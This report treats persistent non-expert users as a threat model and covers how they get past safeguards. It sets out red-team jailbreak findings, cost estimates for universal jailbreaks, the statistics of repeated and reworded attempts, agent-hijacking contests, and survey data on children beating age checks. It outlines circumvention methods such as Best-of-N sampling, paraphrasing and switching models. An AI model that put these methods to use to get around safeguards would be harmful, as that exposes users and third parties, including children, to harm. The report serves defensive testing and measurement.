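# Persistent amateurs as a threat model: how non-expert users get around safeguards, and how to test for it

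## Who the persistent amateur is, and whom safeguards are usually tested against

Safeguards are measures meant to stop users of online services and AI models from reaching certain content or functions. Examples include chatbot refusals, filters, age checks and parental controls. Many of the people who get around safeguards are amateurs who have no training in security or AI. They put little work into any one try, and when it fails they try again or ask a friend. For example, a mother in the United Kingdom caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil to get past a platform's facial age estimation, software that guesses a person's age from an image of their face. The platform verified him as 15. *Children are drawing moustaches on their faces to fool online age checks*, by Farrant, takes the story from a survey report by the British online-safety organisation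 Internet Matters. It is one mother's account and doesn't show how often this happens.

Circumvention means getting blocked content or functions despite a safeguard, whether by defeating it, avoiding it or using someone else's access. The boy did this with his moustache. A jailbreak is narrower. It is an input that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The moustache was not a jailbreak, because nobody asked the age-estimating software for anything forbidden. The boy got in because the software estimated his age incorrectly.

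A universal jailbreak works across a range of prohibited requests, but testers differ on what qualifies. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, counts an attack as universal in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as cyber attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reserves the term for jailbreaks that can get a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, which excludes those that only produce a single toxic reply.

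A red team attacks a system so that its owner learns where it fails. Before the team starts, someone has to decide whom it will imitate. This is the threat model, a stated assumption about who will try to defeat a safeguard and with what skill, resources, goal and patience. OpenAI's July 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for its GPT-5.6 models lists mid-tier nation states, cyber terrorist groups and cybercrime operations, along with "moderately skilled, low-resourced individuals" and, for biological weapons, novices. The list includes nobody like the 12-year-old with a pencil. That is reasonable enough in a document about catastrophic harm, but a good result against the listed attackers doesn't show whether the boy would succeed.

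### What "low-skill attacker" runs together

People who include the persistent amateur in a threat model tend to use a phrase like "low-skill attacker", which covers at least four separate things. The first is skill, meaning what the person knows about the system and its weaknesses. The second is effort per attempt, meaning the time, money and care that go into one try. The third is the number of attempts, which depends on patience and on whether anything bad happens after a failure. The fourth is the origin of the method, since a person may find a way around the safeguard or copy one from somebody else.

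Skill, effort and number of attempts don't always go together in practice, as FAR.AI's leaderboard shows. Its headline figures assume "a low-effort attacker", who is sensible to test against but differs from the boy. The testers had broken known jailbreaks down into building blocks and written a toolkit that recombined the blocks automatically, and they sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. An attacker with that toolkit needs little skill and almost no effort per attempt, but makes far more attempts than a person would type by hand and relies on a tool that took experts to build.

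Four figures help to keep the dimensions apart. The entries below are typical positions, and real people will stray from them.

| Figure | Skill | Effort per attempt | Number of attempts | Origin of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious child | None to speak of | Seconds or minutes | A few at a sitting, perhaps over months | Guesswork, or copied from friends and online clips |
| Hobbyist | Self-taught, sometimes considerable | Minutes to hours | Many, because trying is the fun of it | Often found, then shared |
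| Buyer of a ready-made tool | None needed | Low, plus the price | Few by hand, though the tool may make thousands | Copied whole |
| Expert | High | Hours or days | As many as the job allows | Known methods first, then new ones |

Persistent amateurs include children, buyers and many hobbyists. Hobbyists are hard to classify because they lack professional training but, after a year of practice, may know more about one particular chatbot than a professional does. Buyers are also hard to classify, because the skill that matters is the seller's.

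These users also learn methods from one another. An 11-year-old girl in the Internet Matters research had seen clips online of other people fooling a face check, so she did not have to invent a method herself. FAR.AI reports that the parts of some of its successful jailbreaks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. It is therefore a mistake to assume that less skilled users are less dangerous, because a child who copies a method may do as well on that one attempt as the person who invented it.

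### Harm to the user and harm to others

The boy put himself at risk, whereas someone who gets a model to help with growing a pathogen puts other people at risk, which is what the AI companies mean by misuse. The two cases need different tests because a failure looks different in each.

On misuse, OpenAI writes in the GPT-5.6 system card that it is "less concerned about a single model response bypassing one defensive layer". It hypothesizes that a person trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so frequent refusals or account bans would hinder them. For cyberattacks, it argues that useful help takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that if every turn needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker rises "exponentially". OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which work on every turn.

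Whether an attacker's effort grows "exponentially" with the length of the task depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the task needs *n* turns, and each turn gets through with probability *p*, independently of the others. If one refusal ruins the whole run, the attacker needs 1/*p*ⁿ runs on average, which grows exponentially with *n*. If the attacker can retry only the turn that failed, the expected number of tries is *n*/*p*, which grows in proportion to *n*. With *p* at one half and ten turns, that is 1,024 runs in the first case and 20 tries in the second. OpenAI's argument therefore works best where a refusal has lasting consequences, such as a ban, and less well where the attacker can simply try again.

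Some people think narrow jailbreaks matter. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak that led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch.

Harm to the user differs from harm to other people. If a child asks a chatbot how to hide an eating disorder from a parent, a single reply can do all the harm, without a universal jailbreak. A wrong answer is a partial success for the safeguard when the user is a would-be poisoner, but a wrong answer about a safe dose could leave a child worse off than a right one. The correct reply also depends on who is asking, since the same passage may be fine for an adult and unsuitable for a 13-year-old. A ban makes a weapon-builder lose their place in a long task, but a child may just switch to another account.

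Developers already test for both harms, but under separate headings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists an evaluation of responses to users under 18 and evaluations of jailbreaks in single and multi-turn conversations. Both kinds of evaluation are relevant to a 14-year-old who keeps trying after a refusal.

### What expert testers report

The most prominent public results on safeguards come from experts working on misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes how the institute's red team works with leading AI companies, posing as an attacker and trying to extract answers that the company's policy forbids. The team has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems give forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

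If every system fails, testers can still compare them by how long each took to break. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, testing both on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability in the earlier model. The later model took more than 7 hours and required a new attack. The institute puts the increase in time at roughly 40-fold.

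Safeguards have improved, but unevenly. Davies says his team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. Among recent models from different companies, some took around 30 minutes and others around 5 hours. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, are especially hard to defend because users can remove the refusals and switch off any monitoring. Smarter models are not much safer. In data from a public attack competition, the institute found that a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute credits the gains to the money and work that companies put into defences, and biology has received the most of both.

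Results from 2026 do not show a steady climb. The Decoder reported that the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final fix. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks it knew of, and the institute expected further red teaming to find similar ones. In November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported that its two newest models were less resistant to jailbreaks than earlier ones and that it had adjusted their refusals in response. None of these numbers directly extends the 40-fold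 comparison, because the six hours was for cyber attacks rather than biology.

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker using its toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for an attack that worked in every domain tested and $24 for cyber attacks alone. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was under $300. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would likely cost more than $14,000.

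GPT-5.6 Sol thus withstood several hundred thousand automatic recombinations of known tricks, while experts had broken pre-launch versions of GPT-5.6 within hours. Fixes that OpenAI made in between may explain some of the difference, but the two results are compatible because the tests used different kinds of attackers. FAR.AI itself found that for some models, jailbreaking expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

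### What an expert hour measures

Expert hours measure how long a particular skilled team, starting from the attacks it already knows, took to find a jailbreak that works reliably across a set of prohibited requests. Davies calls this "a pretty rough metric", but it is useful for comparing two defences against the same team. It is also a plausible minimum for anyone less skilled who starts from nothing. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to *develop* a similar attack.

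The 40-fold figure, however, compares two different tasks. The 10 minutes covered finding and applying a method that was already public, while the 7 hours covered inventing one. If somebody posts a new method and the developer does not block it, the next person needs only the time it takes to copy and paste. If two services each withstood a red team for seven hours, but the attack on one stayed in a confidential report while the attack on the other reached a popular video, the number of teenagers who get through could differ by many thousands.

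The institute also measures how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak in one of the most heavily defended domains, while most amateurs want one answer, on a subject where the defences may be far weaker. The institute found that even within a category of misuse, some models answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. A user who happened to make one of those requests would have needed no expertise and only one attempt. FAR.AI argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several others, so overall protection is only as strong as the weakest model within reach. A safeguard that takes seven hours to break does little to stop a user who can switch to a model that can be broken for $58.

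Testing by experts can also overstate the danger from amateurs. The institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could follow it. This concern matters much less when the harm is to the user, since a child may be harmed just by reading the reply.

The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the institute's results as "controlled tests, not real-world use". A red team's success after seven hours is one result from one team. To estimate from it how many ordinary users would succeed, one would have to know how many people try, how often each tries again after a refusal, how likely a single try is to work, and how quickly a working method spreads.

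## Theory: how many weak attempts add up

The per-attempt success rate is the chance that one try gets past a safeguard. For someone who keeps trying, the figure that matters is the cumulative success rate, the chance of getting through at least once in a series of tries. It follows from the chance of failing every time. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* stays the same and the tries don't affect one another, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The cumulative success rate is therefore

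1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A user with a 2% chance per try who tries five times gets through with probability 9.6%. A less skilled user with a 0.2% chance who tries 50 times gets through with probability 9.5%. The extra tries almost fully make up for the lower skill because the formula gives roughly *n* × *p* when *n* × *p* is small, and that is 10% for both users. At half a minute per try, 50 tries take 25 minutes. Each extra try adds less as *n* × *p* grows, so 50 tries at 2% succeed with probability 63.6%, well short of the 100% that multiplication would suggest.

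### Why an average success rate misleads

The formula describes one person with a fixed *p*. Testers usually have an average over many people, and putting that average into the formula gives too high an answer. Suppose half the users have a 4% chance per try and the other half have no chance, perhaps because they never think of the right kind of approach. The average is 2%, which the formula turns into a 63.6% chance of getting through within 50 tries. In fact, only 43.5% of users get through, because most of the 4% users have succeeded by then and most of the remaining tries come from people who cannot succeed. The total can never pass 50%, however many tries everyone makes, because half the users have no chance.

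Treating a mixed group as if every member had the average *p* always overestimates its success rate over two or more tries. (1 − *p*)ⁿ is then a convex function of *p*, so by Jensen's inequality the share that fails all *n* tries is larger in a mixed group than in a uniform group with the same average.

A short test hardly reveals the difference. After five tries, 9.2% of the mixed group and 9.6% of the uniform group have succeeded at least once, and a tester with only those totals would need tens of thousands of users to tell the groups apart. Letting people continue after a success and recording who succeeded helps, because in the mixed group anyone who has succeeded once has a 4% chance on the next try, double the average.

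Someone reading usage records might also wrongly conclude that a safeguard has improved. Among users in the mixed group who have failed 50 times, almost nine in ten belong to the half with no chance of success, so the success rate on the next try is about 0.5%, down from 2% at the start, even though no user's chances have changed.

The same pattern appears in a US government test of agent hijacking, in which planted instructions make an AI agent do something its user never asked for. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when the testers repeated each attack several times. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each try, two independent tries would have raised the rate to 81.5%. The measured rate was lower even after several tries, so some attacks must have worked nearly every time while others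 kept failing.

### How success grows with repeated sampling

Language models generate text partly at random, so they may refuse a request now and answer it a minute later. This makes repeated attempts easy to study. Researchers have mostly measured differences between requests rather than between users, but the same mathematics applies to both.

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) set the pattern for this work by sending many slightly altered versions of each forbidden request and counting the attack as successful if any version worked. The negative logarithm of the success rate fell roughly as a power law, *aN*⁻ᵇ, where *N* is the number of tries and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model. Because a power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, the paper could forecast results from a tenth of the samples by extending the line.

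The power law was puzzling because the formula above implies that the failure rate should fall exponentially, with each further try multiplying it by the same factor, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used the 2024 data on 159 harmful requests to show that the failure rate did fall exponentially for each request. The average fell more slowly because a few requests had a tiny *p*. They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent *b* only if the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*ᵇ⁻¹. Llama 3 8B was an exception, which is consistent with this explanation because every request succeeded within the allowed number of tries, leaving no resistant ones to slow the average decline. Whether the power law is exact remains in dispute, since Biroli (2026), in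 *Escaping Alignment*, found that the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows.

Even an unaltered request can eventually succeed if it is repeated. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models without any jailbreak. They first recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

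| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column is a better guide to what happens when 10,000 people each ask a question once than when one person asks it 10,000 times, which nobody does. In that column, the two models that tied on a single answer are ten points apart.

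Amateurs are more likely to reword a refused request than to repeat it. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trickery, and found that the chance of a harmful answer could shift by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. In the mixed group above, half the users had no chance of success however often they tried. If each rewording instead drew a new chance, either 4% or zero with equal odds, every user would average 2% per try and 63.6% would get through in 50 tries. A test that repeats one fixed wording will miss the effect of rewording.

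More tries can also reverse the ranking of attack methods. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random changes to the letters of a request with an attack written by a specially trained model. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the trained model's attack did better on the first try, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

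All of these figures depend on how the tester decides whether a try worked. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), repeating unchanged requests succeeded 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a model judged the content of the answers, and about 42% in the authors' informal reading. Scoring errors add up over repeated tries, just as successes do. A judge that wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes will report a break in 39.5% of 50-try series even if the safeguard never fails.

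### Forecasting from a small test

A safeguard that blocks every attempt in a test can still fail against a persistent user. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a user who tries 50 times has a 39.5% chance of getting through at least once.

Using the average *p* for every request makes a forecast too high. Estimating *p* separately for each request tends to make it too low, because any request that didn't break in testing gets an estimate of zero and is forecast never to break. Feng and colleagues measured this second error by using 100 tries per request to forecast the share of requests that would break within 1,000 tries. The forecasts from separate estimates missed by 12 percentage points on average. In one case the forecast was 63% and the true figure was 75%.

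Their own method missed by 1.7 points. It assumes that the values of *p* follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and fits the curve to the number of successes on each request. It therefore treats requests with no successes as hard instead of impossible. To forecast the share of requests still unbroken after *N* tries, it multiplies the share still unbroken after *n* tries by (*n*/*N*)^α. For example, if half the requests are still unbroken after 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 20% should still be unbroken after 1,000.

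Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* after finding that straight lines fitted to small samples often forecast success rates above 100%. Both methods can handle requests that received different numbers of tries, which would help a tester who fitted the curve to users instead, since some people try more often than others. The fitted curve describes only the mix of requests or users in the test, so a forecast for a different mix may be wrong.

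Very rare failures need another approach, because a developer may test a thousand requests and then receive millions. If request *i* has a chance *p*ᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer among all of them is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The requests with the highest *p*ᵢ usually account for most of this risk, and a small test may contain none of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the highest values that such a test would miss. They measured *p*ᵢ for each test request and converted it to a score, −log(−log *p*ᵢ). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. They fitted a line to the top ten scores and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

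When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the truth. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a danger is remote or close, but less useful for predicting how many persistent users will succeed. A user with a 0.2% chance of success per try has a 9.5% chance of succeeding within 50 tries, while a user with a 2% chance per try has a 63.6% chance. Most of the misuse experiments measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but misses other ways of giving the same information. The researchers also found that the total risk could be high even when no single request was likely to succeed.

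The authors tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test requests from the same source as the later ones. Rare events are still hard to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a behaviour occurs under realistic prompts, also loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

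### What the formula leaves out

These forecasts assume that each attempt is independent and has a fixed chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues say this excludes people who adjust their next attempt in response to the last refusal. Jones and colleagues also list adaptive users as a limitation of their work.

Learning between attempts can greatly increase a user's overall chance of success, even over a few tries. A user with a constant 1% chance per try has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. If the chance rises by one point each time, from 1% to 5%, the overall chance is 14.2%. The US standards agency NIST saw a similarly large effect among experts. An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the hijacking attacks that had worked on its predecessor, but success rose sharply once a red team developed new attacks for that model.

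It is harder to say whether amateurs learn from refusals. In *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied repeated failure among applicants for US medical research grants, startup founders and terrorist organisations. The last failure before a success was better than the first, which would not happen if success were only luck, though the evidence was weaker for startups. Long runs of failure were also more common than luck would predict, whereas they would be rare if everybody learned. Yin, Wang and colleagues suggest that some people build on their earlier attempts while others keep starting afresh and stagnate. The two groups began with similar performance, and those who eventually succeeded had not failed more often than those who never succeeded. A grant application takes months and comes back with reviews, while a chatbot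 refuses within seconds and may explain nothing, so the study gives reason only to expect that users will differ in how much they learn.

In the public hijacking competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), successes against each model rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, so the totals show no sign of learning. Individual players may still have improved without it showing there, because they could switch targets at any time and a few skilled players strongly influenced the results.

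Most people also stop at some point. Suppose that after each failure a user tries again with probability *s* and otherwise gives up for good. The chance of eventually getting through is then *p* / (1 − *s*(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 2% and *s* is 80%, a user who kept failing would make five tries on average, and the chance of success is 9.3%, close to the 9.6% for exactly five tries. If *s* is 98%, the average rises to 50 tries and the chance of success to 50.5%, well below the earlier 63.6% for exactly 50 tries. Many users leave early and the extra tries of the most stubborn don't make up for them, so average patience is misleading for the same reason as average skill.

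The service can also end the series of attempts. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) modelled threats over whole sessions, using a public game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a password. A session ends when the player wins or stops playing. Over five weeks, they collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions, or about eight prompts per session. They estimated that locking players out after three blocked attempts would have stopped 75% of the attacks that got past every defence, because those players had usually triggered the defences earlier. The lockout would also have affected some legitimate users whose requests looked suspicious.

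In the simple formula, a ban after three failures caps *n* at three, so a user with a 2% chance per try gets through 5.9% of the time. A user who opens five accounts in turn gets 15 tries and a 26.1% chance. A ban also works only if the service notices the failures, and a refused request is easier to notice than a child holding a different face up to a camera.

Displacement means moving to another service, account or device that lacks the safeguard. In the first service's records, it looks the same as giving up. Suppose users make five attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, and those who fail all five switch to a chatbot with weaker safeguards and try once more with a 50% chance. The first service would record a success rate of 9.6% per user, but each user's overall chance of getting the content would be 54.8%.

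### From one user to a population

Copying has the largest effect of all, because a single discovery can serve many users. For a whole population,

expected circumventions = users × share who try × cumulative success rate + copied successes

Copied successes include only people who had not already got through on their own. When *p* differs between groups of users, the cumulative rate must be calculated for each group and then averaged, because calculating it from the average *p* would give too high a figure.

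In a hypothetical service with a million users, 5% try to get around a safeguard. Each of these 50,000 people makes five tries with a 0.2% chance of success per try, so about 1% of them, or 500 people, succeed at least once. One of them posts their method online. Another 20,000 users see the post, a tenth of them try the method, and it works for 60% of those, which adds 1,200 successes. The total is about 1,700 people, most of whom copied the method instead of finding one themselves.

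Public competitions suggest that attempts with a low success rate do add up when many people make them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but every model eventually produced every type of forbidden behaviour tested. The attacks also worked on models that were not in the contest, so a method that one user posts may work on several services. The participants had signed up to break these systems, so their persistence does not show how persistent ordinary users are.

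A better safeguard affects the two terms of the expression differently. If the developer of the invented service halves the chance of success per try, independent discoveries fall from 500 to 250, but somebody will still almost certainly find and post a method, so the 1,200 copied successes remain and the total falls by only 15%. Leaving the safeguard as it was but blocking the posted method in time to stop half of the copiers would prevent 600 circumventions.

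If each try becomes a thousand times less likely to work, with a chance of two in a million, the 250,000 tries produce an average of 0.5 discoveries, and the chance of at least one is 39%. If whoever finds a method always posts it and the post spreads as far as before, the expected number of circumventions is still about 470, more than a quarter of the earlier total.

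## What children report about age checks and parental controls, and what usage records show

In BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey the UK government commissioned and published in July, 39% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they had got around an age check at least once, and another 14% said they had tried and failed. So about half reported trying, and roughly three quarters of those reported succeeding at least once.

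The government wanted the survey because of the Online Safety Act. Since July 2025, the Act has required services that children are likely to use to keep harmful content from them with "highly effective" age checks. BMG Research surveyed 2,299 young people through online panels over twelve days in May 2026. Of these, 2,029 made up a nationally representative sample. The other 270 had recently used a virtual private network (VPN), a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country, and were included to give the researchers more VPN users to analyse. Weighting kept this extra group from distorting the totals. A parent usually answered some questions first and then passed the device to the child, although 217 of the 16- and 17-year-olds took the survey directly. Some children may have admitted less because a parent had just handed them the device, and others may have exaggerated.

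| | 11–12 | 13–15 | 16–17 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got around a check at least once | 28% | 43% | 43% | 39% |
| Tried and never succeeded | 16% | 16% | 11% | 14% |
| Share of those who tried who succeeded | 64% | 73% | 80% | 74% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Older children who try are more likely to have succeeded, but they have also had more years to do it. The equal figures for the two older groups are odd, because a lifetime total can only grow as a child gets older. The 16- and 17-year-olds may have forgotten entering a false birthday years earlier, or younger children may now face age checks at an earlier age.

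### Which checks children beat, and how

The simplest age check in this survey was self-declaration, which accepts whatever the user says. Of the children surveyed, 57% had encountered a tick box and 56% had been asked for their date of birth. Advanced age checks require evidence, and 45% had encountered at least one: 26% a face scan, 17% a request for an identity document, 17% a payment card check and 14% a third-party identification app.

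Most of the reported circumvention seems to have involved self-declared ages. Of the children who had got around a check, 63% had pretended to be someone old enough. When these children were asked how, the most common answer was a false date of birth (45%). Another 11% had used a parent's or relative's identification, 5% had used someone else's, and 6% had used an altered image or a disguise. That 6% is about one in 70 of all the children surveyed. All of these shares are rough, because they come from an open question that many children skipped.

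It is harder to tell how well the advanced checks held up, because the results don't separate successes by type of check. Six in ten of the children who had got around a check had met an advanced one, such as a face scan, but they may have got around only a simpler one. Children thought the advanced checks were much more effective. Among those who had met each kind, 86% rated an identity document effective at keeping people their age out and 73% said the same of a face scan, compared with 50% for a date of birth. Most of those who had ticked a box thought it was useless.

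Of the children who had pretended to be older, 71% said it was easy, as did 64% of those who had used settings or tools to change their apparent location. These figures leave out children who tried but never succeeded, who presumably would not have called it easy.

Just over half of children (53%) had deliberately chosen a website, app or game to avoid age checks, coincidentally the same share as had tried to get around one. Of all children, 37% had chosen a service because it had no check and 34% because its check was easy. Choosing services this way was most common among 13- to 15-year-olds (58%), but 47% of 11- and 12-year-olds had done it too. The researchers warn that some children may have been thinking of websites that don't need an age check. Online games were the main attraction of services without checks, and some games are suitable for a 12-year-old, so the 53% probably overstates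 how many children were looking for something a safeguard should have kept from them.

Half of the children who had got around a check had learned how from friends their own age, the most common source. Only 21% had worked it out themselves, even though the most common method, typing a false birth date, takes little skill. This suggests that more children copy a method that worked for someone else than discover one on their own. Children could name several sources, and 18% mentioned online videos, 11% a brother or sister and 10% a parent. In homes with four or more children, 54% had got around a check, compared with 35% in homes with one. Those who wanted adult content relied more on videos (28%) and older friends (26%), and just 14% of them had worked it out alone.

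The survey also asked the children who had got around a check what might make them less likely to do it again:

| Deterrent | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Checks that are harder to get around or feel more accurate | 44% |
| Worry about a permanent account ban | 40% |
| A message to parents if the child tries | 39% |
| Better understanding of the risks | 36% |
| Worry about trouble with parents | 36% |
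| Clearer punishments for false information | 28% |
| Checks that the child must repeat regularly | 28% |
| None of these | 12% |

Each deterrent appealed to fewer than half of the children. They were also guessing about their future behaviour, and the existing deterrents had already failed to stop them. Understanding the risks looks like the weakest deterrent, because most of these children already understood them: 49% named upsetting content as a possible consequence, 45% named talking to strangers, and only 6% said that none of the listed risks applied to them. A ban deters only if it lasts. A 12-year-old girl in another study said that TikTok blocks her from livestreaming whenever it detects that she is under 18, but they "only ban me for 10 minutes", and then she goes live again.

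Of the children who had got around an age check, 51% (20% of all children) had afterwards seen some kind of harmful content within the past three months. But children mostly came across such content while scrolling. Among those who had seen violent content, two thirds had come across it that way and only 8% had searched for it. Explicit sexual content was the most closely linked to circumvention. Among children who had got around a check and had recently seen such content, 35% had seen it only after getting around one.

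### A second survey and the industry's reply

The girl with the ten-minute bans took part in a focus group for Internet Matters' *The Online Safety Act* (May 2026), which also reported the moustache story. Its main evidence is a survey of 1,270 children aged 9 to 16 and their parents, carried out between 15 September and 1 October 2025, about two months after the new rules took effect. Of the children, 32% said they had bypassed an age check in the past two months. They had entered a false birth date (13%), used someone else's login (9%) or device (8%), used a VPN (7%), used someone else's ID (6%), or shown a random photo to a face check (3%). These shares add up to more than 32% because some children had used more than one method.

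Nearly half of the children (46%) thought age checks were easy to get past, and 17% thought they were difficult. The report became known for its more colourful examples, such as video game characters turning their heads for the camera, but those came from seven focus groups in February 2026 with 23 children and 21 parents. Focus groups can show that a trick exists and sometimes works, but not how common it is.

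Companies that sell age checks interpret the figures differently. The Age Verification Providers Association's *Response to Internet Matters report* argues that a false birth date "is not a failure of age assurance technology" because a service that relies on typed birth dates has no real check to defeat. It calls the use of borrowed logins and devices "collusion" and compares it to an adult buying age-restricted goods for a child. It also says that moustaches and cartoon faces should not get past a properly built face check, which tests whether a live person is in front of the camera, and that if they do, the service has installed the check badly.

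The association is right about birth dates, and headlines about a third of children beating age checks obscured its point. But excluding every child who had entered a false birth date still leaves 19% who had used only other methods. The two methods aimed most directly at an advanced check are using someone else's ID and submitting a random photo. Between 6% and 9% of all children had used at least one of these within two months, depending on how many had used both. The share would be higher among children who had encountered an advanced check.

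The argument about bad installation matters to anyone choosing a supplier, but less to someone judging how well a particular service protects children. Children face whatever version the service installed, so if it accepts a 12-year-old with a drawn moustache, the safeguard has failed, even if a better product was available.

### Why the two surveys disagree

The headline figures of 39% and 32% are closer than they should be, because the government survey by BMG Research asked 11- to 17-year-olds whether they had ever got around a check, while Internet Matters asked a younger group only about the past two months. The results for the youngest children are especially hard to reconcile. In the government survey, 28% of 11- and 12-year-olds had ever got around a check, yet 29% of those aged 12 and under in the Internet Matters survey, including some nine-year-olds, had done so in the past two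 months.

The wording of the questions probably explains most of this. Internet Matters gave children a list of methods, which helps them remember and includes things they might not think of as getting around an age check, such as picking up a parent's tablet. The government survey used a general question about success. Internet Matters asked what children had done "to access" things they were too young for, so its figure may also include failed attempts, in which case it is better compared with the 53% who had ever tried. Internet Matters also warns that children may have remembered events from before the two-month period.

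The timing of the two surveys should have pushed the figures the other way, because children had more age checks to get around in May 2026 than in September 2025. The *Use of Age Assurance Report 2026* (2026) from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes the use of age checks over the year as being on "an unprecedented scale". Neither figure is wrong, but their average would have no clear meaning. The Internet Matters breakdown by method is more useful than either total for testing a particular service.

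### Under-16s who stayed on social media in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop anyone under 16 from holding an account, which goes further than requiring checks on harmful content. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, considers ten platforms to be covered, including Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty if a child under 16 keeps an account, so they have one less reason to lie about it.

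eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the ban until March and April 2026. The share with an account on at least one of the ten platforms fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. About seven in ten of those who had an account before the ban still had one, and 5% of all the children had an account when they had not had one before.

A much larger share, 81.5%, had used one of the platforms in the past four weeks, down only slightly from 85.9%. The law restricts accounts, so this figure can include children who did not defy the ban, such as those who watched YouTube without logging in or looked at TikTok on a sister's phone.

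The reasons for keeping an account show that even the 42.1% is a poor measure of circumvention. The table compares the children's answers with parents' answers in eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026), which surveyed 898 parents of 8- to 15-year-olds in January and February. Respondents could give more than one reason.

| Why the child still had an account | Children | Parents |
|---|---|---|
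| The platform had not asked for proof of age | 50.2% | 66.8% |
| The account already listed an age of 16 or over | 37.1% | Not an option |
| The platform's age check got the child's age wrong | 18.2% | 23.7% |
| The child used another method, such as make-up or someone else's ID | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| A parent helped | 10.9% | 7.6% |
| The child opened a new account after losing one | 8.5% | 10.3% |
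| The child used a VPN | 7.4% | 6.7% |

Half of the children with accounts had kept one at least partly because a platform had never checked their age. A child can also pass a check without any trick if the software overestimates their age. One parent reported that both of their children, aged 13 and 15, had passed a face check as over 16. The industry's reply to Internet Matters does not address this kind of failure in an advanced check.

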